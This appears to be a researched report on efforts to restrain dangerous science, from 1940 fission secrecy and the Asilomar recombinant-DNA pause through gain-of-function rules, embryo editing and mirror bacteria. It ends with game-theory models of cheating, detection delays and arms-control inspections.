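Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin and chairman of a new subcommittee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would clear the harmless papers for publication and circulate the sensitive ones to a few researchers. It would publish the sensitive papers later, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the censorship covered all American fission research. Breit's method worked better than Szilard's because he had official standing and needed the consent of a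 few editors rather than every laboratory. The war also helped him, since France was falling. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

In at least one important case, scientists whose papers were held back still got credit for them. Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that Glenn Seaborg's group sent the journal two letters reporting the discovery of plutonium, which stayed unpublished until after the war. The journal's editor eventually asked a former declassification official whether it would be proper to print such papers, but warned him that it was probably too late to stop some of them (APS News, 2024).

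### Did the secrecy make a difference?

The best evidence that withholding results made a difference is Germany's failure to use graphite. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured carbon's tendency to absorb neutrons at 7.5 millibarns, just under the maximum of 7.8 that a colleague had calculated a reactor could tolerate. Bothe advised against graphite, and the German project turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Fermi's unpublished figure was 3.0. Weart argues that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, since it could have shown the Germans that their result was wrong.

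Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give reasons to doubt this. They attribute the German decision to the available graphite, which contained too much boron, a strong neutron absorber. Another German scientist found the boron months after Bothe's test. In its February 1942 review of the project, the army acknowledged the impurities but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the cleanest raw material, in January 1940. Fermi's team succeeded with graphite only after finding an exceptionally pure coke from Pennsylvania.

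A German manager claimed after the war that his firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940, but the Americans wanted 250 tons for their first reactor. Fermi's figure might have encouraged the Germans to keep looking, but they would still have lacked the necessary coke. The silence also hurt the Allies, because British reactor researchers, following the lead of French scientists who had escaped to England, neglected graphite too.

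The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. But a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books questions whether this letter was decisive. According to a summary of Holloway's work by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet intelligence had learned from a spy in London in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Breit's committee controlled only scientific journals, and Soviet researchers had also read about American and German progress in a 1940 *New York Times* article.

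In her 2015 case study of Szilard, Grace thinks the secrecy probably slowed the German project on balance, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the study, summarises it in *New report* (2015) but says that nobody has independently vetted the conclusions. The later graphite research supports her view that the secrecy may have made little difference, but weakens her claim that it slowed the project.

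Wellerstein thinks the lasting result was the review system itself, which passed from the journals to civilian officials and then to the army. Its founders expected it to be temporary, but much of the secrecy outlived the war. Such secrecy can also hinder later restraint. Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe think it harms deliberation and the trust rivals need to cooperate. Szilard was never trying to slow the technology everywhere. In August 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible, and he later helped build the first reactor.

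### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to object that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment, and later asked other scientists to hold back too.

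By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made such experiments much easier. They used an enzyme to cut DNA and joined the pieces to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. The result is called recombinant DNA. Scientists who heard about the work at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and Berg led the committee it set up.

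In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where such bacteria did not already have it in nature; and
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

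They asked for caution, but not a halt, in splicing other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Britain's Medical Research Council told its own laboratories to observe the pause.

### Asilomar and the rules of 1976

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Most were scientists, joined by a few lawyers and more than a dozen journalists. The participants had almost no data on the risks. Some, including James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the pause without new restrictions. Others could not agree on how dangerous particular experiments were.

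They reached agreement by matching containment to estimated risk. An experiment that copied what bacteria do in nature needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets or special rooms. The British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted a second barrier, using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The participants recommended that a few experiments remain on hold, including splicing DNA from highly dangerous germs. On the last evening, lawyers reminded the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, which helped them focus. Nearly everyone voted for the final statement the next day.

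The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference ended, and its guidelines came out in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one of the kind used for the deadliest viruses. They also set three levels based on how weak the bacteria were. A random mixture of primate genes needed stricter containment than fish genes because it might include a virus able to infect people. Some experiments remained banned. The NIH could withdraw money from an institution that broke the rules, but companies using their own money did not have to follow them.

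That summer Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory alarmed the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on work at P3 and above, which it later extended. It also appointed a review board of residents, including nurses, an engineer and a heating-oil dealer. After hearing months of testimony from both sides, the board advised letting P3 work proceed with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council wrote this advice into law and banned P4 work in the city.

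The best-known breach happened in early 1977 at the University of California, San Francisco, where researchers were racing a Harvard group to copy the rat insulin gene. They used a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the agency's director had not yet certified. When they learned it wasn't certified, they destroyed the material and repeated the work with a plasmid that was. The public found out only in September, from a report in *Science*. The breach created little danger, since the NIH had certified the original plasmid by then. But it showed that a competitive laboratory could break the rules for weeks before anyone outside noticed.

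The rules then loosened as evidence came in. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists tested Berg's original worry by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The virus was far less infectious in that form than on its own. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no federal approval.

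### Why the biologists' pause held

In 1974 few laboratories had the enzymes and skills for recombinant DNA work, and several of their leaders had signed Berg's letter. A biologist who ignored it would have defied the people who reviewed his papers and grant applications. In 1939 Joliot-Curie received his request from Szilard, who held no post. Fermi, a colleague whose opinion would have mattered to him, wrote to him about other things.

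Funding reinforced the effect. Most of the American laboratories depended on the NIH, and many of the British ones on the Medical Research Council. The physicists of 1939 had no such funder, and the French feared they would lose money they needed if they didn't publish. Szilard came to see the problem and suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the publications they would lose.

The pause also restricted scientists only slightly. It covered only particular experiments and lasted seven months, until Asilomar. In his cable, Szilard proposed delaying publication until physicists were certain that no harm would follow, but he did not say who would decide. Berg's letter set up a meeting to make that decision. After Asilomar, scientists could resume most of the deferred work once they had suitable containment, though making and approving the weakened bacteria took longer than many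 expected. They also had reason to agree on rules because they feared that Congress would otherwise write stricter ones.

The pause is therefore a good model for delaying research for a few months to assess a risk. It is a poor test of whether scientists would permanently give up something valuable, because the fears faded and the biologists never had to decide whether to abandon promising research that had proved dangerous. Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, so the main evidence that everyone complied is that no breaches were reported.

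### What Asilomar left out

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to begin and end the pause. Later critics have added that the organisers reduced a broad question, about what people should do with the power to alter living things, to a technical one about laboratory accidents.

The organisers also set aside deliberate misuse. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building up Biopreparat, which would use the new genetics to develop weapons. Commercial interests were also involved. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, before the NIH guidelines came out.

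Defenders reply that a meeting of a few days could settle a narrow safety question but not the ethics of genetics or the control of weapons, which governments had just addressed in the Biological Weapons Convention. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that admitting journalists had helped win public trust. He also thought the scientists could act together partly because most of them worked for public institutions, and that a similar effort would come too late once companies dominated a field.

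The defence is convincing about the length of the agenda but less convincing about leaving out the public. The Cambridge board studied the same question as the experts and let the research continue, so including ordinary citizens earlier would not necessarily have wrecked the agreement. Asilomar could hardly have stopped a secret state weapons programme, so its success is evidence about preventing accidents among willing scientists, but provides little evidence about controlling a government that wants the dangerous technology.

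In February 2025 about 300 people returned to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The organisers invited ethicists, lawyers, security specialists and artists as well as scientists, and they put biological weapons on the agenda, along with the use of AI in biology and the release of engineered organisms. With so many subjects to cover, participants drafted a collection of appeals, called "entreaties", to researchers, governments and funders, rather than attempting a single set of recommendations like that of 1975. One opposed the creation of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The appeals are not binding, and there was no equivalent of the 1975 NIH committee to make them conditions for receiving a grant.

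## Have later limits on risky biology held?

Since Asilomar, scientists and governments have tried to limit other kinds of biological research. Influenza researchers kept a voluntary pause for a year, then resumed where national rules allowed. One scientist in China broke a widely shared rule against editing the genes of future children. Laboratories have kept to a 14-day limit on growing human embryos, though for most of the limit's history they could not have grown them any longer. The newest effort is to persuade scientists not to create mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make.

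### The influenza pause of 2012

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. That December an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to omit details from the laboratories' papers that would let others repeat the work.

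On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers from around the world announced a 60-day halt to experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals (Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days*, 2012). Fouchier and Kawaoka had promoted the idea with the advisory board's chairman, Paul Keim, and they modelled it partly on the biologists' pause of the 1970s (CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*).

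The planned 60-day pause lasted a year because governments needed longer to review their safety rules. Canada decided that such viruses required the highest level of containment, while Dutch advisers thought the level below it, with extra precautions, was enough for Fouchier's laboratory. *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012), written by three of the scientists who had started the pause, argued that researchers with their own government's approval should go back to work. The advisory board had meanwhile changed its mind about secrecy, and both papers had appeared in full by June.

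Forty scientists declared the pause over in January 2013, but only for countries with clear rules. The United States, the largest funder of influenza research, did not yet have such rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. Kawaoka, who depended on American government money, had to wait. Fouchier also received American funds, but he had other funding and expected to restart in the Netherlands within weeks, the public radio station WFDD reported.

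Nobody is known to have broken the pause. But as in 1974, nobody inspected the laboratories, and the people who stopped the work also decided when to resume it.

### The American funding pause of 2014

The U.S. government imposed the next halt in October 2014. That summer, federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. The White House stopped new funding for research expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, which is usually called gain-of-function research. The NIH also told scientists to stop work on 21 existing projects, then exempted five on influenza and five on MERS, so only about half remained fully paused.

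The US pause on funding some gain-of-function research lasted until December 2017, when the health department set up a committee to review such proposals before they were funded. The agencies that wanted to fund a project decided whether to refer it, and by 2022 the committee had reviewed only three. Two of those belonged to Kawaoka and Fouchier. The department approved both without announcing it, and the public found out from *Science* in 2019.

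The pause depended heavily on how NIH, the funder, interpreted its own rule, as one disputed case shows. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the pause covered work on bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed some of its grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They let the work continue on condition that EcoHealth stop and report at once if an altered virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. NIH also said the viruses in the project were too different from the covid-19 virus to have been its source. But when American officials wanted the Wuhan records, the institute refused to cooperate, according to The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*. The United States could cut off the money, and later did, but it had no right to search the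 laboratory.

### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, which would have required universities and funders to screen more kinds of pathogen research. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order ended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended that funding elsewhere until a new policy was ready.

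The NIH suspended the funding in June 2025, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. The suspension affected 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease, according to a report on the Chinese site Huxiu. The order had set a 120-day deadline for the new policy. In September, Reason (2025) noted that the deadline had passed without one. The policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

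*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is stricter than earlier rules, which let reviewers approve dangerous work if they thought the benefits justified it. It forbids federal agencies to fund research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, making it harder to treat or recreating an extinct one. Researchers first assess their own proposals, and a single independent body must review any project they think might fall under the ban. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers report no such risk. Scientists or universities that violate the policy can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

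It is hard to tell how strict the prohibition will be, because someone has to judge which consequences are significant. Under a footnote, officials are also to weigh the possible medical benefits, which restores some of the balancing the ban seemed to remove. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The suspension began as a stopgap, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until the review body exists and agencies have issued guidance. That guidance was due in mid-November 2026, some 17 months after the suspension began.

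### What funding rules reach and miss

A funding rule can apply to research outside the grant it is attached to. According to the University of Maine, the NIH's 2025 notice suspended its support for unfunded collaborations as well as funded ones. Under the 2026 policy, any institution that receives federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research and report dangerous work funded by others. A large university has a strong reason to comply, because concealing one experiment could endanger grants held by hundreds of its other scientists.

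The need for this reporting requirement became clear in 2022, when researchers at Boston University described an altered covid virus they had made. NIH officials asked why they had not been told about the experiments. The university answered that it did not have to tell them because it had paid for the experiments itself, although NIH grants had helped develop the tools. Under the new policy, the university would have to report such work if it met the definition. It still would not be required to stop, because the ban covers only federal funding and the policy merely "strongly encourage[s]" institutions to prevent work funded in other ways.

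A company that takes no federal money doesn't have to report anything. The policy asks it to adopt similar checks and warns that not doing so may hurt its chances of getting federal funding later, but this doesn't matter to a firm that never plans to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The main exception is a programme that controls who may hold listed pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. The 2026 policy states in its first footnote that stopping all such research by American organisations would take an act of Congress.

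Fifty years later, the guidelines that followed Asilomar still apply only to institutions that the NIH supports. A replacement that the NIH proposed in August 2026 would extend them to natural pathogens but keep this limit (NIH, 2026).

American influence over research abroad depends on American grants, and the United States is making fewer of them. The Economist found that the NIH made 38 percent fewer awards a year to projects with foreign components in 2025 and 2026 than in the three years before. Refusing to fund risky work at a foreign laboratory keeps American money out of that work, but it also leaves the United States with less say over how the laboratory operates and fewer reports from it.

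### Heritable editing of human embryos

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to all later generations. By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made such changes much easier, and Chinese researchers had tried it on embryos that could not develop into babies. That December, scientists from many countries met in Washington at a summit organised by the American, British and Chinese scientific academies. In their statement, the organisers called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed that doing so was appropriate. They let laboratory research continue, and set no date or procedure for deciding whether these conditions had been met.

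Nearly three years after the statement, in November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. According to Chinese investigators, He raised the money himself and avoided supervision, and someone forged the ethics approval. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had objected to him in private, but none of them alerted the public. The gene-splicing pause had been enforced mainly by scientists' desire to keep their colleagues' respect, but colleagues' disapproval did not stop He's experiment.

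In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan. Two collaborators received lighter sentences. China then criminalized implanting edited embryos, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

Eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* in March 2019 for a moratorium with a fixed term, perhaps five years, during which no country would allow edited embryos to be used for pregnancy. Each country could then decide for itself, after giving notice and holding a public debate. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1974 letter, was one of the 18. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, did not sign because she preferred strict regulation to a moratorium. Governments never adopted the proposal as a common rule.

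Many countries already had rules of their own. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues published a survey of 106 countries, 96 of which had relevant laws or guidelines. Seventy-five prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of those allowed exceptions. About 30 had no clear prohibition, but none explicitly permitted it. The survey counted written policies, including unenforceable ones like China's in 2018, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to someone who broke them.

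Even so, He Jiankui's breach did not start a rush of similar experiments. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he also wanted to produce gene-edited babies, but Russia's health ministry called it premature and he did not go ahead. No births of gene-edited babies are publicly known beyond those from He's experiment. The prison term He received probably deterred some people. It also helped that his experiment gave nobody an advantage that others felt they had to match.

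Private money is now putting more pressure on the rule against heritable editing. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on the practice. By the end of that year at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards it. Preventive had raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said it would first study whether the technique could be made safe.

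Funding rules give the government little control over these companies, because Congress has refused since 1996 to pay for research that destroys embryos, and American embryo research has long relied on private money. But since 2015 Congress has also barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and a clinical trial cannot lawfully begin without the agency's clearance. This ban applies to privately funded companies too, but only in the United States. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked at the United Arab Emirates as a possible site, and Bootstrap Bio has considered Honduras.

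### The 14-day limit

The physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe fertilised a human egg outside the body, which led to the birth of the first "test-tube baby" in England in 1978. Governments then had to decide what researchers could do with such embryos. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a 14-day limit on keeping them alive in the laboratory. At about that point the first sign of the body's axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990 and backed it with criminal penalties and a licensing authority. At least a dozen countries adopted the same limit in law, and scientific societies elsewhere included it in their guidelines.

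Supporters often cite the rule as a success because it drew a clear line, survived for decades and let valuable research proceed. For most of that time, however, it restricted scientists almost not at all, because embryos in the laboratory seldom survived much beyond a week. In May 2016 two teams, in Cambridge and New York, reported growing them for 12 or 13 days and said they had stopped because of the limit. In the same issue of *Nature* as one of the reports, three bioethicists and policy scholars proposed reconsidering the rule.

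In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on growing human embryos in the lab for more than 14 days. Its guidelines now let a specialist committee consider longer experiments where national law permits them and the public has had a chance to discuss them. In 2024 Britain's licensing authority recommended extending the legal limit to 28 days, a change only Parliament can make. Supporters of an extension hope to learn why many pregnancies fail in the third and fourth weeks.

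No laboratory is known to have broken the 14-day limit, and the two teams of 2016 obeyed it when it first restricted their work. But scientists changed their guidelines within five years of that point, after more than 30 years in which few had reason to challenge the limit. The legal limit has lasted longer than the professional one, partly because scientists can revise their own guidelines but have to persuade a legislature to change a law.

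### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life mostly uses one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, recognise their targets by shape, so they might fail to stop it.

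In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror organism could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread uncontrollably. They published a 299-page technical report with the article. Several had hoped to create mirror life but changed their minds while studying the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. One, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her work towards a mirror cell. The group asked scientists not to make mirror organisms, and funders not to support attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. It did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

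Nobody can test the danger of mirror bacteria directly without making them, so the argument relies on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria and mirror molecules. Some of that knowledge suggests less danger, since a mirror bacterium could use fewer nutrients. Even so, the warning has persuaded most specialists who have spoken publicly. Scientists and officials discussed it further at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium that year.

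Influenza researchers paused after they had made their viruses, but restraint on mirror life would have to begin long before anyone creates it. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that its creation is 10 to 30 years away. Another 2026 RAND report argues against waiting for warning signs, because there may be few reliable ones and it could already be too late by the first successful experiment. It recommends that the United States work with China from the start, since the materials and skills are available in many countries and an agreement among allies alone might provoke a race (Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*).

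The American policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, though the ban appears only in a footnote to the policy's definition of dangerous research. Huxiu reported that no government had yet passed a law against creating them. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but nobody could have done so by now, so this doesn't show that laboratories are holding back. The evidence on whether they have stopped working towards one is mixed. Adamala and others have stopped, while RAND reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell.

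The harder dispute is about where to set the limit. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing mirror life is proving difficult even though specialists broadly agree that nobody should make it. Some of the components that would bring a mirror cell closer would also help chemists make mirror drugs, so a limit set early enough to be safe would restrict useful research now. A limit on the finished organism alone would restrict almost no current work, as was true of the 14-day limit on embryo research before 2016. For mirror life, the American policy limits only the finished organism. It also leaves out purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution on its list of concern is involved.

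## Why does restraint depend on what others do?

Kate Adamala has stopped working towards a mirror cell, but her decision will prevent mirror bacteria only if every other capable laboratory also holds back. The benefits and risks of restraint for a country or laboratory depend on whether its rivals show restraint too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, helps to show when restraint makes sense and how quickly cheating must be detected.

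### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to race for a dangerous technology or hold back. The numbers below show how good each outcome is, for A first and then for B, in two games.

| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| A races, B holds back | 5, 0 | 3, 0 |
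| A holds back, B races | 0, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Theorists call the payoff for racing alone T, for temptation. The payoff for mutual restraint is R, and the payoff for mutual racing is P.

In the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects tempted to inform on each other, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing (T) and 3 by holding back (R). If B races, A gets 1 by racing (P) and 0 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) calls the lack of a central authority "fatal to the collective good" when countries play this game only once.

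In the assurance game, everyone does best when both sides hold back, so each side wants to hold back if it is sure enough that the other will too. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates this with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. With the numbers in the table, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that B will. If being left behind were a disaster worth −5 instead of 0, A would need to be at least 75 percent sure.

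Jervis thinks this fear of exploitation is the main driver of the security dilemma, in which the weapons one country buys for its own protection make others less safe. A country that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. For this reason, some American analysts argued around 1960 that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better.

It is often hard to tell which game two countries are playing, because that depends on what their leaders want. If Gromyko was right that Stalin would never have given up making a bomb, the Soviet Union of 1946 was in something like a prisoner's dilemma. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons fits neither game, since his advisers thought the United States was better off without them whatever other countries did. Leaders may also race because they overlook the alternative. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army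 memorandum about building a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, or if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

### How long can cheating go unnoticed?

Rivals usually deal with each other repeatedly, so a country that cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later. How much this matters depends on δ, the weight a country puts on the next round relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff in the next round counts for 90 percent of its value now, and one in the round after that for 81 percent. A country may have a low δ because it is impatient or doubts that the agreement will last. Political scientists call the influence of later rounds the "shadow of the future", and *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) discusses ways to lengthen it.

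Suppose each side holds back until it notices the other cheating, then races for good. A country that always holds back receives R in every round, which is worth

*R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)*

If cheating goes unnoticed for L rounds, the cheat receives T in each of them and P in every round afterwards. This is worth

*T(1 − δ^L) / (1 − δ) + δ^L P / (1 − δ)*

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

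*δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)*

With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, restraint is still the better choice if cheating goes unnoticed for six rounds, because 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53, but not if it goes unnoticed for seven, which gives 0.48. Permanent restraint is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 with a six-round delay and 30.9 with a seven-round delay. At δ = 0.7, restraint is the better choice only if cheating goes unnoticed for no more than one round.

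The delay an agreement can tolerate also depends on the other payoffs. At δ = 0.9, it could tolerate a delay of 13 rounds if mutual restraint were worth 4 instead of 3, or 8 rounds if mutual racing were worth 0 instead of 1. These results fit Jervis's argument that countries are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from cooperation and lose more from its breakdown.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee restraint. If A expects B to race in every round, A should race too, so mutual racing can also last forever. Jervis points out that endless repetition makes the prisoner's dilemma resemble the stag hunt, in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to. He suggests building that expectation by breaking a large bargain into small steps. If two countries each scrap 1,000 missiles at once, a country that cheats can end up 1,000 ahead, but it can gain only 100 if they scrap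 100 at a time and check after each step. The steps also have to expose both sides to similar risks, which the stages of the Baruch Plan did not do.

In practice L lasts until someone responds to the cheating, which may be long after someone notices it. The first UN sanctions on North Korea came 13 years after it refused the inspection. If a round lasts a year and δ is 0.9, a 13-year delay lowers the left-hand side to 0.25, well below the 0.5 that restraint requires. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that the US government is usually "loath" to act on breaches because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, better inspections would shorten only part of the delay.

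### First-mover prizes and fast progress

Cheating becomes more tempting if the first country to get a technology can use it to win a war or dominate a market before anyone catches up. In the repeated game, this means a larger T. If T rises from 5 to 10, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.78. An agreement can then tolerate a delay of at most two rounds at δ = 0.9, and even a one-round delay is too long at δ = 0.7. Once T exceeds 21, a one-round delay is too long even at δ = 0.9.

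A decisive lead could also make punishment useless. The calculation so far assumes that a cheat's payoff falls to P once its rival responds. If the cheat is so far ahead that it keeps a payoff of 4 even after its rival starts racing, it does better than the 3 it would get under mutual restraint, and it would cheat however much it valued future payoffs.

If leaders believe a technology will give their country an advantage, that belief can undermine an agreement even if it is wrong. Nixon believed this about multiple-warhead missiles when he passed up a ban on them.

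The faster a technology advances, the more a cheat gains from the same delay in detection. Suppose a round is the time the technology takes to advance by one generation, and inspectors need a year to expose a cheat. If a generation takes a year, the cheat gains one round. If it takes two months, the cheat gains six rounds, the most at which restraint can hold when δ = 0.9. If it takes one month, the cheat gains 12 rounds, far above that limit.

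This example assumes that δ stays at 0.9 for each generation, however short. That makes sense if the main worry is that the next generation of technology will make the agreement obsolete. If δ reflected only ordinary impatience, a shorter round would bring it closer to 1, and the tolerable delay would be about the same in months. Even then, a cheat could build a larger lead in those months, which raises T.

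### Why inspections are hard to agree

Shortening the delay usually means watching a rival more closely. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this monitoring is the main obstacle to agreement. Arms races are expensive, they write, so rivals could both gain by agreeing to stop, but they seldom do. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a country can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

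In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches it. In each period, the secret effort has some chance of succeeding and some chance of being discovered. The first state will comply if the benefits it risks losing outweigh what it expects to gain by cheating. Compliance therefore requires a minimum level of monitoring, which is higher if the state can arm quickly or if success would greatly change the balance of power. By this reasoning, a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, since one hidden bomb matters more when the other side has none.

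A state can safely allow only so much inspection, because inspectors may also learn where to strike. If they learn too much, the watching state may do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Suppose a country will comply only if cheating has at least a 60 percent chance of being detected each year, but inspections that achieve more than 40 percent would show its rival what to bomb. No level of inspection could then ensure compliance without exposing the country to attack. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

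In their model, the two states could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed whether each state was complying and nothing else. Perfect monitoring would expose cheating as soon as it began, so the other state would be no worse off than if it had never signed. Cooperation is harder to sustain in the repeated game above because a state that cheats always gets at least one round in which its rival is still holding back.

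Coe and Vaynman test the theory on several historical negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because the ships took several years to build and spies could see the work. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, since a country could call up trained civilians or convert aircraft factories to military production. France insisted on inspections for any limits on these forces, but Britain refused. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried in 1933 that inspectors would see the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning Britain's depleted military stocks. Revealing the shortage would have encouraged enemies and given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

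Iraq in the 1990s had a similar problem. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam lived in them, and the United States was supporting plots against him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security, and the Central Intelligence Agency had placed agents in the inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places connected with Saddam's safety. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons.

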